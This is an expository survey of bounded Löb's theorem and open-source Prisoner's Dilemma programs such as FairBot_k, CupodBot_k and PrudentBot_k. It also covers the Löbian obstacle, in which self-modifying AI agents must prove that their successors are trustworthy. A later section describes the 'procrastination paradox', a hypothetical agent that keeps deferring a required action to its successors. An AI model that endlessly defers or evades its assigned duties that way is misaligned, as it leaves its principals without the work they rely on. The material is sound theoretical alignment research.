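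*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) removed the assumption. Its theory is PA with two extra constants, for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one is 0 and the other is 1. Its theorem covers the case f(k) = k. If the theory proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k above some number, then for every sufficiently large k, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. The whole argument has been verified in Lean. The new version uses standard first-order logic, while an earlier one by the same group, as Levine notes, used a proof calculus designed for the purpose.

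Duclaux and colleagues measure the length of a proof in symbols. In their calculus, a proof is a tree, and each node carries a finite set of formulas. The length includes every symbol at every node, even if the same formulas also appear at the node above. When a proof shows that something exists by giving an example, the length includes the example too. This makes proofs longer than in a calculus where a line can refer back to earlier ones, but it ensures that only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols.

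For this measure they prove bounded inner necessitation with a polynomial E of degree 16. They first derived the bounded Löb's theorem assuming inner necessitation, which took about 23,000 lines of Lean. Proving inner necessitation took another 96,000. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, but Lean checks every step, so the result does not depend on trusting them. A human reader has to examine only ten definitions, such as those of proof length and the bounded box, to confirm that the theorem states what it should.

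A polynomial is enough because the proof applies E only to very short proofs. Line 4 needs a verification of a proof of λ(k), and by line 9 that proof has only O(log k) symbols. We can therefore choose g(k) = (log k)². With E(n) = n¹⁶, the verification in line 4 has (log k)³² symbols, and k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k.

The threshold implied by "eventually" can be very large. With base-2 logarithms, k exceeds (log k)³² only above 2^256, or about 10^77, even ignoring all constants. If E were quadratic, the threshold would be 65,536. The degree 16 is an upper bound that sufficed for the theorem, and checking a proof probably takes much less work, as Friedman suspects for ordinary calculi.

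### How much length does Löb's theorem add?

The Lean proof does not give a number for the threshold either. Duclaux and colleagues show that inner necessitation is true in every model of their theory. By Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, it therefore has a proof in that theory, but the theorem does not bound the proof's length. The threshold depends mainly on N, which includes that length.

Levine therefore poses a quantitative version of the problem, in which □ again places no limit on proof length. Suppose S proves □P → P in k symbols. By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. Levine asks for the smallest function F(k, |P|), where |P| is the length of P, such that P always has a proof in S of at most F(k, |P|) symbols.

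The twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem gives a rough upper bound on F. The proof uses the assumption, with its k symbols, at line 8. By line 10 we have a proof of λ whose length is k plus a number of symbols that depends only on P. Line 11 applies D1 to this proof, which takes about E(k) symbols. The other steps are short by comparison, so if E is a polynomial, F is at most a polynomial too. F also cannot be much smaller than k, because adding a short final step to any proof of P gives a proof of □P → P.

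For k = 1,000, a bound of 10k would allow a proof of P with 10,000 symbols, while a bound of k¹⁶ would allow one with 10⁴⁸. Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard theory, and for an explicit budget above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. The suggested first step is to choose a weak theory and two simple programs, run the bounded proof search, and record the smallest k at which the programs cooperate. Repeating this for a family of programs could indicate whether the required budget grows polynomially with the length of their code.

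## 2014 to 2026: Programs that cooperate by bounded proof search

FairBot_k is a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Two players who care only about their own payoffs therefore both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

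This argument assumes that neither player's choice can depend on the other's. Suppose instead that each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could get more by submitting a different one. Mutual cooperation can be the outcome of such an equilibrium. In the simplest example, both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had already described such programs in the 1980s, and later authors call them CliqueBot. Against CliqueBot, a player gets 2 by submitting CliqueBot too, and at most 0 with any other program.

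But CliqueBot defects against a version of itself that has one extra comment or is written in another programming language. A more useful program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written.

### From FairBot to FairBot_k

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of source code with a search for proofs. Its FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. For two FairBots with different source code, let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

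1. By the definitions of the two programs, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, and both programs cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev found this result first. It holds even if the two programs search for proofs in theories that contradict each other, as long as the theories share a part strong enough for the argument.

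FairBot accepts proofs of any length, so a program that ran its search would never halt against DefectBot, which always defects. Barasz and colleagues therefore treated their programs as arithmetical formulas. They expected bounded versions of all their results to hold with the right parameters. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, were less sure that existing results were enough to show this.

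The bounded Löb's theorem is enough to show that FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself when k is large enough. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". The program's definition gives □_k p(k) → p(k), with a single proof for all k. By the theorem, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for all large enough k, so both searches find a proof and both programs cooperate. If k is too small for any such proof, both defect.

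No opponent can exploit FairBot_k by defecting while it cooperates. FairBot_k cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates too, and the theory proves only true sentences about what programs do. So no program gets a payoff of 3 against FairBot_k. Two copies with a large enough k are in equilibrium, since each gets 2 and neither player could get more by switching to another program.

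### Why neither program has to go first

Most people expect two copies of FairBot_k to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none answered correctly at first. At later talks to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% predicted that the proof search would reach its limit without finding a proof. They reason that each program cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will cooperate, so a proof about the first program would have to contain a proof about the second, which would have to contain another proof about the first, and so on.

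A proof that both programs cooperate does not have to follow their searches step by step. The proof from the bounded Löb's theorem instead uses a sentence λ(k), which states that if λ(k) itself has a short proof, then both programs cooperate. A general argument about how proofs combine shows that λ(k) is true, and the rest follows in O(log k) symbols. The programs also do not wait for each other. Each one goes through a finite list of texts, and whether the list contains a suitable proof is a fact of arithmetic that does not depend on which program runs first.

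The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. CupodBot_k cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. Two copies of CupodBot_k defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot_k, unlike FairBot_k, never defects against a program that cooperates with it. The derivation is the same as for FairBot_k, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

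Critch discusses another objection to FairBot_k's choice. If the two copies run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, neither answer affects the other, so it seems that either copy could gain by printing "defect". But a copy that printed "defect" would have different source code, and its opponent would have read that code and found no proof of cooperation.

### Two different programs with different budgets

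Critch's second theorem covers programs that differ in both code and budget. Let S be the theory in which the programs search for proofs, and let G be an increasing function. A program A_k is G-fair if S proves the following for every opponent with source code of length ℓ: if "the opponent cooperates with A_k" has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, then A_k cooperates. One example is FairBot_k with its budget raised to k + G(ℓ). As before, let E(n) be the number of symbols needed in S to verify a proof of n symbols.

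**Theorem (Critch).** Suppose there is a function f such that

- f(k) grows faster than E(C log k) for every constant C, but more slowly than k;
- G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ) for every ℓ.

Then for any two G-fair programs A_k and B_k there is a number r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than r.

The proof applies the bounded version of Löb's theorem to the sentence p(k), "A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above k". Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Substituting the numerals for a particular m and n gives a proof that those two programs cooperate. This proof has about 4f(k) + 2 log m + log n symbols and must fit within both programs' budgets.

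B_n's budget has to grow with the length of its opponent, because the proof would not always fit in n symbols. If n is 1,000 and m has a million binary digits, B_n usually cannot even write down the sentence "A_m cooperates with B_n" within that limit. The source code of A_m contains the number m, so it has more than log m symbols, and G adds more than 6f(m) symbols to B_n's budget. That covers 4f(k) + 2 log m, and the remaining log n symbols easily fit within n. The same reasoning works for A_m. Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate, which gives □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all large k, as the bounded Löb's theorem requires.

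How large G must be depends on E. If E is linear, as Critch expects for practical proof systems, f(k) can be (log k)² and G(ℓ) can be 7ℓ². For an opponent with 10,000 symbols of code, this adds 700 million symbols to the budget. If E were a polynomial of degree 16, the best bound proved for a specific theory, f(k) could be (log k)¹⁷ and the budget for the same opponent would grow by 7 × 10⁶⁸ symbols.

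### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems in 2022. The third was to show that FairBot_k, which they call "DUPOC" for "defect unless proof of cooperation", defects against CupodBot_k while CupodBot_k cooperates.

The paper points out that a symmetry argument for this outcome is inconclusive, because the proof checker need not treat cooperation and defection alike. The argument is that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two should choose opposite actions. FairBot_k cannot be the one that cooperates, because CupodBot_k would then exploit it, so FairBot_k should defect and CupodBot_k should cooperate. But if 1 stands for cooperation and 0 for defection, for example, a proof that a program outputs 0 may be shorter than the corresponding proof for 1. One search could then succeed while the other fails.

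Duclaux and colleagues made the argument work in their extension of PA, where the two actions are perfectly symmetric. The extra axiom does not specify which of the two action constants, c_C for cooperation and c_D for defection, is 0 and which is 1. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any proof and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. The axioms of PA do not contain these constants, and the rules of inference treat all constants alike. The extra axiom turns into its mirror image, which the theory also has as an axiom. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence with exactly the same number of symbols.
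2. Sentences refer to programs by code numbers, and a plain numeral would stay the same under the exchange. The authors therefore refer to each program by a term that contains c_C and c_D, so that the exchange turns the name of FairBot_k into the name of CupodBot_k.
3. FairBot_k searches for a proof of "CupodBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". CupodBot_k searches for a proof of "FairBot_k defects against CupodBot_k". The exchange turns each sentence into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
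4. If both succeeded, FairBot_k would cooperate and CupodBot_k would defect. FairBot_k would then have found a proof of a false sentence, which is impossible.
5. So both searches fail. FairBot_k defects and gets 3, while CupodBot_k cooperates and gets −1.

This holds for every k, including small k. It also means that, for each k, "CupodBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" is a true sentence with no proof of at most k symbols. The theorem covers only theories with this symmetry, so a coding that favours one of the actions might give a different result.

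If the two programs accept proofs of any length, the outcome is the same, but the reason is simpler. Each program looks for a proof that the other's search fails. By Gödel's second theorem, PA never proves that a sentence has no proof, because that would also prove PA consistent. This argument doesn't apply when proof length is bounded, because PA can then prove that a search fails by checking every proof within the bound.

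### DIMCID always defects

Critch and colleagues also introduced DIMCID, for "defect if my cooperation implies defection". DIMCID_k searches for a proof of at most k symbols that if DIMCID_k cooperates, then the opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. They gave mutual cooperation as its outcome against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, in an exercise marked as easy. This seems obvious, since no action of DIMCID_k could make CooperateBot defect.

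Duclaux and colleagues proved that it is wrong for large k. Let p be "DIMCID_k defects" and q be "the opponent defects". "If not p, then q" means the same as "p or q", which follows from p alone, so adding a few symbols to a proof of p gives a proof of "p or q". If that proof fits within the budget, DIMCID_k finds it and defects, which makes p true. So p is true if it has a proof slightly shorter than the budget, and by the bounded Löb's theorem, p is provable for all large k. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so DIMCID_k defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

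An "if … then" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so DIMCID_k can make the sentence true by defecting. This also answers another of the ten problems, the outcome of FairBot_k against DIMCID_k. Since DIMCID_k defects for large k, FairBot_k finds no proof that DIMCID_k cooperates, and both defect.

Duclaux and colleagues solved a third problem by constructing a bounded version of PrudentBot, a more selective variant of FairBot. They reduced a fourth to an open question about proof length.

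### Eight programs in a population

The same authors studied which programs do well when many different ones are available. They used the payoffs given above and these eight programs:

| Program | Cooperates if and only if |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
| TitForTatBot | the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
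| EBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its action |
| FairBot_k | it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
| CupodBot_k | it finds no proof that the opponent defects against it |

The outcomes are for large k, and Lean has checked the proofs of all of them except those for FairBot_k's games against DBot and EBot. Those two outcomes depend on an open question about proof length, so the authors assumed that FairBot_k does not find the proof it needs.

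They first computed all equilibria, allowing players to choose among the programs at random. There are 21 extreme equilibria, from which one can obtain all the others by mixing. They fall into three groups:

- In 16 of them, both players always cooperate and get 2. They use only FairBot_k, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.
- In one, each player chooses CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 3/2 on average.
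- In four, both players always defect and get 0. They use DefectBot, sometimes mixed with OBot.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot_k with probability at least 1/9. Suppose a player chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t, and otherwise FairBot_k. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so its expected payoff is 3c. In equilibrium this can't exceed 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation, so c is at most 2/3. OBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against FairBot_k, so 2c + 3t can't exceed 2. Together, these two conditions imply that c + t is at most 8/9.

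Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows when its average payoff is above the population's average. The simulations started from 1,000 randomly chosen mixtures of the eight programs, and every population reached full cooperation. FairBot_k survived in all of them, with a final share of at least 15%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived alongside it in 955 populations, and FairBot_k was the only survivor in eight.

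The result changes little under other assumptions. If FairBot_k does find the proofs it needs against DBot and EBot, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, while the other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends. When two "troll" programs were added, one that cooperates with every program except FairBot_k and one that cooperates with every program except CupodBot_k, full cooperation emerged in 97.5% of the populations.

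A more serious limitation is that proof search doesn't reduce a program's payoff in this model. Once everyone cooperates, FairBot_k and CooperateBot both get 2. If proof search reduced FairBot_k's payoff even slightly, its share of the population would shrink in favour of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. After CooperateBot's share passed two thirds, DefectBot would earn more than 2 and could spread.

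### Simulating the opponent

A program can also run its opponent's code and copy the result. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it in an endless regress, and neither halts. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its action. When two copies play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates immediately, and every program above it then cooperates too. With ε = 0.01, the chain has 99 simulations on average.

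The program is easy to write and needs no proofs about its opponent. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) see this as its main advantage, since it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. But unlike FairBot_k, the program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

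It also fails with three players. Each program must simulate two others, so with ε = 0.01 every simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, and the process usually never ends. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the simulation depth in advance. Each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so their depth is always smaller, and a program at depth 0 acts immediately.

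With shared random numbers, such programs can reach in equilibrium any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs that compare source code, like CliqueBot. Cooper and colleagues show that without shared random numbers, programs based on simulation cannot reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which ones they can reach is an open question.

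Researchers have also begun using language models to write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the models developed strategies that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it.

### The missing budget and the cost of search

FairBot_k is unexploitable for every k, but the theorems guarantee cooperation only when k is large enough, and the explicit threshold that Levine asks for is still unknown. Two of the ten problems from 2022 are the more general tasks of developing a logic that tracks proof lengths and writing a program that uses it to calculate the budget needed in any given game. Rough estimates are possible only in the simplest cases. Critch and colleagues note that 10 symbols are too few to prove that DefectBot defects, but a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty.

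Even with a known threshold, a program that tried all texts in alphabetical order would take too long, because the search time is exponential in k. Duclaux and colleagues call this search computationally impractical, and they determined the outcomes by proving theorems about the programs instead of running them.

Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search does not matter for the theorems. If both programs start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that, with a good search method, two copies of FairBot_k could cooperate on an ordinary computer. But someone would first have to write down the proof of cooperation, and the Lean formalisation shows only that it exists.

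Searching in a better order also does not help when there is no proof to find. Against DefectBot, FairBot_k could save time by also looking for a proof that its opponent defects and stopping when it finds one. This would not work against CupodBot_k. CupodBot_k cooperates, so there is no proof that it defects, and there is no proof of at most k symbols that it cooperates. FairBot_k would have to check every text on the list before defecting.

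## 2013 to 2026: Trusting one's own proofs and proving that a search fails

FairBot_k defects against CupodBot_k because it checks every text on its list and finds no proof. Another program can rely on that failure only if it can prove that the list contains no proof. A similar problem arises when a program hands its work to a successor and must prove in advance that the successor's proofs will have true conclusions. Both tasks require a theory to prove something about its own reliability. Gödel's and Löb's theorems make this impossible when proof length is unlimited. Limiting the length makes it possible, but the proof may be too long for the program that needs it.

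### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied programs that modify themselves or build other programs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their draft paper, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats in each generation. The most straightforward definition of such an agent runs into Löb's theorem.

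Suppose an agent performs an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. To build a faster successor that follows the same rule, the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. Let φ be the sentence "action a is safe".

1. The successor performs a only if it finds a proof of φ in T. So the agent can prove that if the successor performs a, then □φ.
2. To conclude that a is safe, the agent needs □φ → φ.
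3. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ.

The agent would therefore have to prove each action safe beforehand, which is the work it wanted the successor to do.

The obstacle arises only for proofs the agent has not seen. If the successor presents a proof, the agent can check it and use the conclusion. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying systems require every modification to come with a proof. The obstacle would arise again if a modification replaced the proof checker and the accompanying proof had to show that everything the new checker accepts is true.

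An agent can also trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T with □φ → φ added as an axiom for every φ, and let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way. An agent that uses T₂ can trust a successor that uses T₁, and that successor can trust one that uses T, but the series ends there. Starting from T₁₀ allows ten generations of successors.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider formal logic a reasonable starting point because it suits reasoning about a successor's source code, though they concede that it is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They also expect self-improving systems to use some form of formal logic whenever they need very high confidence in a property of that code.

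### What bounded trust costs

If the successor considers only proofs of at most k symbols, the agent needs only bounded reflection, □_k φ → φ. T proves this for every fixed k and φ, because □_k φ can be decided in T by exhaustive search.

This proof does not help the agent, because the agent would have to carry out the successor's entire search itself. A better method uses the partial truth definitions that give short proofs of finite consistency. For theories such as PA, T can use them to prove, in length polynomial in k, that every formula in a proof of at most k symbols is true under a truth definition for depth k. If φ has at most k symbols, T can also prove in polynomial length that φ is true under this definition exactly when φ holds. Together these results give □_k φ → φ, whether or not φ has a proof. The first result is the same for every φ, so the agent needs to prove it only once.

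Establishing general trust of this kind takes a proof at least about as long as a proof of Con_T(k). Suppose T has a short proof that some action b is unsafe. To trust its successor about b, the agent must then prove that "b is safe" has no proof of at most k symbols. Since everything follows from a contradiction, a proof of a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols would yield a proof that b is safe. The agent has therefore also proved that T has no proof of a contradiction up to about length k.

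So an agent can trust a successor whose budget is sufficiently smaller than its own. If an agent needs k² symbols to trust proofs up to length k, one with a budget of 10^100 can trust a successor with a budget of 10^50, which can trust one with 10^25, and the fourth successor has a budget of fewer than two million symbols. If it needs only 2k symbols, the budget halves each time and takes more than 300 generations to fall that far.

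It is unclear whether an agent can trust a successor with the same budget. The agent cannot if every proof of Con_T(k) takes more than k symbols. But the known lower bound on the length of such a proof, k^ε, may be far below k, so it does not rule out trust even in a successor with a larger budget.

An agent that uses a theory T may need far longer proofs to trust a successor that uses a stronger theory U. Pudlák considers sentences stating that every Σᵇ₁ statement with a U-proof of length at most n is true. Σᵇ₁ statements are those whose truth has a certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time. If the agent could construct T-proofs of these sentences in time polynomial in n, it could benefit from U without accepting U's axioms. Whenever U proves that all numbers have some Σᵇ₁ property, the agent could prove that any particular number has it in time polynomial in the number of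 its digits. Pudlák conjectures that for every T there is a U for which these sentences have no T-proofs of polynomial length. The conjecture implies NP ≠ coNP, so nobody can prove it at present.

### Does a limit remove the obstacle?

A common reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff is that the Löbian obstacle does not affect real machines. If a program stops its proof search after a million symbols, the sentences it can prove are not closed under modus ponens, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it. This reply is correct for any fixed limit, because bounded reflection is then provable.

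The proof can still be long, and Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that the agent cannot avoid this in the cases that matter. Suppose a single proof established □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k, so that the statement for any particular k had a proof of only O(log k) symbols. By the theorem, p(k) would itself have a proof of O(log k) symbols for all large k, and the agent could have found that proof without a successor. A single short proof can therefore justify trust at every budget only if the sentences p(k) already have short proofs. Limiting proof length lets the agent prove a trust statement that it could not prove without the limit, but the proof gets longer as the successor's budget grows.

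*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, argues that the obstacle disappears for another reason. Anyone who acts on a logic's proofs must already believe that the logic is sound, although this belief is not part of the logic. The same belief covers other agents' proofs, so an agent can delegate proofs to subordinates with more computing power. One reply is that, as in the series T, T₁, T₂, the logic and the belief together form a larger system, which supports trust in agents that use the original logic but not in agents that use the larger system. The post's solution works for a subordinate that only produces proofs in T, but not for one that needs to trust its own successors.

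Probabilities offer another alternative to proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility.

Too much trust is also a problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the obstacle, is subject to the "procrastination paradox". An agent that has to press a button at some point can reason every day that a trustworthy successor will press it later, and so never press it. The delay cannot go on forever if each successor must have a smaller budget than the last, because the series of successors then has to end.

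### A failed search without a short certificate

Proving that a search fails also proves something about the theory's reliability. Let S be the extension of PA in which the programs of Duclaux and colleagues search for proofs. If FairBot_k faces DefectBot, S easily proves that DefectBot defects. To prove that FairBot_k's search fails, S must also rule out a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof would give S a contradiction.

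Duclaux and colleagues show that a search with budget k can fail without S being able to prove the failure in at most k symbols. Their example is a program called AntiBot_k. Let φ be the sentence "AntiBot_k defects against its copy". AntiBot_k searches for a proof of φ with at most k symbols, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

1. Suppose φ had such a proof. AntiBot_k would find it and cooperate, so φ would be false. But S proves only true sentences.
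2. So the search fails, AntiBot_k defects, and φ is true.
3. A proof of at most k symbols that the search fails, and that AntiBot_k therefore defects, would be a proof of φ. Step 1 has already excluded this.

The sentence φ is a version of δ_k, "I have no proof of at most k symbols", written as a program. Like δ_k, φ has a proof in S of length polynomial in k, but none of at most k symbols. The example shows that some certificates of failure do not fit within the budget, but it does not determine which others do.

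### FairBot_k against a program whose search fails

The question matters when a program cooperates only because its own search fails. CupodTrollBot_k, one of the two trolls in the population simulations, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot_k's. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

When its opponent is FairBot_k, CupodTrollBot_k tries to prove a false sentence. Since S proves only true sentences, the search fails and CupodTrollBot_k cooperates, for every k. The sentence "CupodTrollBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" is therefore true, but FairBot_k cooperates only if this sentence has a proof of at most k symbols.

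Comparing the two source codes gives a short proof that FairBot_k is not CupodBot_k. This is not yet a proof that CupodTrollBot_k's search fails, because an inconsistent theory would prove the false sentence as well. The missing step is the consistency of S up to about length k:

- Suppose S proves that it has no contradiction of up to slightly more than k symbols. Then the false sentence has no proof of at most k symbols, because adding the short refutation would produce such a contradiction. So CupodTrollBot_k cooperates. If this whole argument fits within k symbols, FairBot_k finds it, both programs cooperate, and each gets 2.
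- Conversely, suppose FairBot_k finds a proof that CupodTrollBot_k cooperates. S then proves that the false sentence has no proof of at most k symbols. A contradiction slightly shorter than k would yield one, so S also proves that it has no such contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues verified in Lean that this gives a proof of Con_S(k − O(log k)) with at most k + O((log k)²) symbols.

If S has no consistency proof that short, FairBot_k defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot_k gets −1. The outcome depends on whether S can prove its own consistency up to about k in about k symbols, and nobody knows whether it can.

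The same question leaves other games undecided. Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs: the eight from the population simulations, the two trolls, CIMCIC_k and DIMDID_k. CIMCIC_k cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that if it cooperates, so does its opponent. DIMDID_k defects if and only if it finds a proof that if it defects, so does its opponent. Twelve programs form 78 pairs, counting each program's game against its own copy. The Lean formalisation settles 69 of them for all large k. The other nine are:

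- FairBot_k against DBot, EBot, CupodTrollBot_k and DIMDID_k;
- CIMCIC_k against DBot, EBot, CupodBot_k and both trolls.

DBot, for instance, cooperates with programs that defect against DefectBot. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. To cooperate with DBot, FairBot_k has to prove within k symbols that its own search with budget k fails against DefectBot.

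The game between CupodBot_k and CIMCIC_k was another of the ten open problems from 2022. Its outcome depends on two proof searches. If CIMCIC_k finds its proof, both cooperate. If only CupodBot_k succeeds, by proving that CIMCIC_k defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CupodBot_k cooperates and CIMCIC_k defects. If either search succeeded, there would again be a short proof of consistency.

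FairBot_k's game against CupodBot_k is not among the nine, although CupodBot_k also cooperates only because its search fails. The symmetry between the two actions determines that game's outcome and implies that this certificate never fits within k symbols.

### Why the known bounds do not decide the question

Pudlák's upper bounds on the length of finite consistency proofs seem relevant here but are not precise enough. For PA, and so for S, the bound is a polynomial, so the proof could have k² symbols, which is too long for a program that stops at k.

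The linear bound covers only theories with finitely many axioms, in a calculus with the C-rule, which introduces a name for an object that a proof has shown to exist. Even if the bound applied to S, it would guarantee only a proof of at most ck symbols, for some unspecified constant c. If c were 2, the proof could be twice as long as a program with a budget of k could read. A constant below 1 would settle FairBot_k's game against CupodTrollBot_k in favour of cooperation for all large k.

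The known lower bounds do not show that no certificate fits either. That would require proving that every proof of Con_S(k) needs noticeably more than k symbols. The best known lower bound, which is for the calculus with the C-rule, is a constant times k/(log k)². For S itself, the Lean formalisation's degree-16 polynomial for proof checking would give only about k^(1/16).

The answer may also depend on the calculus. Pudlák's proofs are lists, in which any number of later lines can use an earlier one. Duclaux and colleagues' proofs are trees, in which every use of a lemma needs its own copy of the lemma's proof, and the length includes all the formulas at every node. Pudlák warns that turning a list into a tree can lengthen it exponentially. The cut rule allows a better conversion, which carries earlier lines as assumptions, but even this can roughly square the length. Squaring does not matter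 when the question is only whether length grows polynomially. Here, however, a factor of two could change the outcome of a game, so we can infer little about one calculus from a linear bound for the other.

The uncertainty disappears if FairBot's budget is a sufficiently large polynomial in k, because the consistency proof then fits within that budget and FairBot will cooperate with CupodTrollBot_k.

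### PrudentBot with and without a budget

A similar problem came up in 2014 for programs that accept proofs of any length. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if and only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA⁺, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

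PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no program can exploit it.

The second condition requires the stronger theory, PA⁺. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove its own consistency. PA⁺ can prove this, since it proves that PA is consistent, and PA would be inconsistent if it proved that DefectBot cooperates, because it already proves that DefectBot defects. The same reasoning in PA⁺ shows that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so the second condition holds in both games. Löb's theorem then establishes mutual cooperation, as it does for two FairBots.

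If both conditions referred to PA, PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with its copy. Using a theory even stronger than PA⁺ would do no harm and would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), which generalises PrudentBot, tracks the difference between PA and PA⁺ only in proofs that involve it.

Duclaux and colleagues' bounded version, PrudentBot_k, uses S for both conditions and allows each proof at most k symbols. They worked out its games against 14 programs, including its own copy, for large k. Six outcomes depend on whether the necessary certificates of failure fit within the budget:

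| Opponent | If they do not fit | If they fit |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k | both defect | both cooperate |
| CIMCIC_k | both defect | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot_k | both defect | both cooperate |
| EBot | only EBot cooperates | both cooperate |
| CupodBot_k | only CupodBot_k cooperates | both defect |
| DIMDID_k | only DIMDID_k cooperates | both defect |

PrudentBot_k defects in the other eight games whether or not the certificates fit. So if they do not fit, it cooperates with none of the 14 programs, not even itself.

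Duclaux and colleagues remark that programs with budgets have no stronger theory to move to, only a larger budget. That is true of their programs, which all search in S, but a designer could have PrudentBot_k use S⁺, which is S plus the axiom that S is consistent, for the second condition. A proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot would then take only O(log k) symbols. Alternatively, PrudentBot_k could keep S and give the second search a budget polynomial in k. Either change should restore cooperation with FairBot_k and between two copies of PrudentBot_k when k is large. This fits Barasz and colleagues' expectation that their theorems hold for bounded programs with the right parameters, but nobody has shown that one common budget is enough.

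## 2016 to 2026: Polynomial-time conditions in logical induction

FairBot_k cooperates only if it finds a proof, but people often have good evidence for a mathematical statement long before anyone proves it. For example, CupodTrollBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k for every k, and someone who had checked this for many values of k would expect it for the next one, even if every proof were too long to find. Levine suggests that a program facing an unfamiliar opponent may need graded confidence, such as a 95% probability that the opponent will cooperate.

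Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then this fact follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so it must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, even for someone who has never calculated the digit. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

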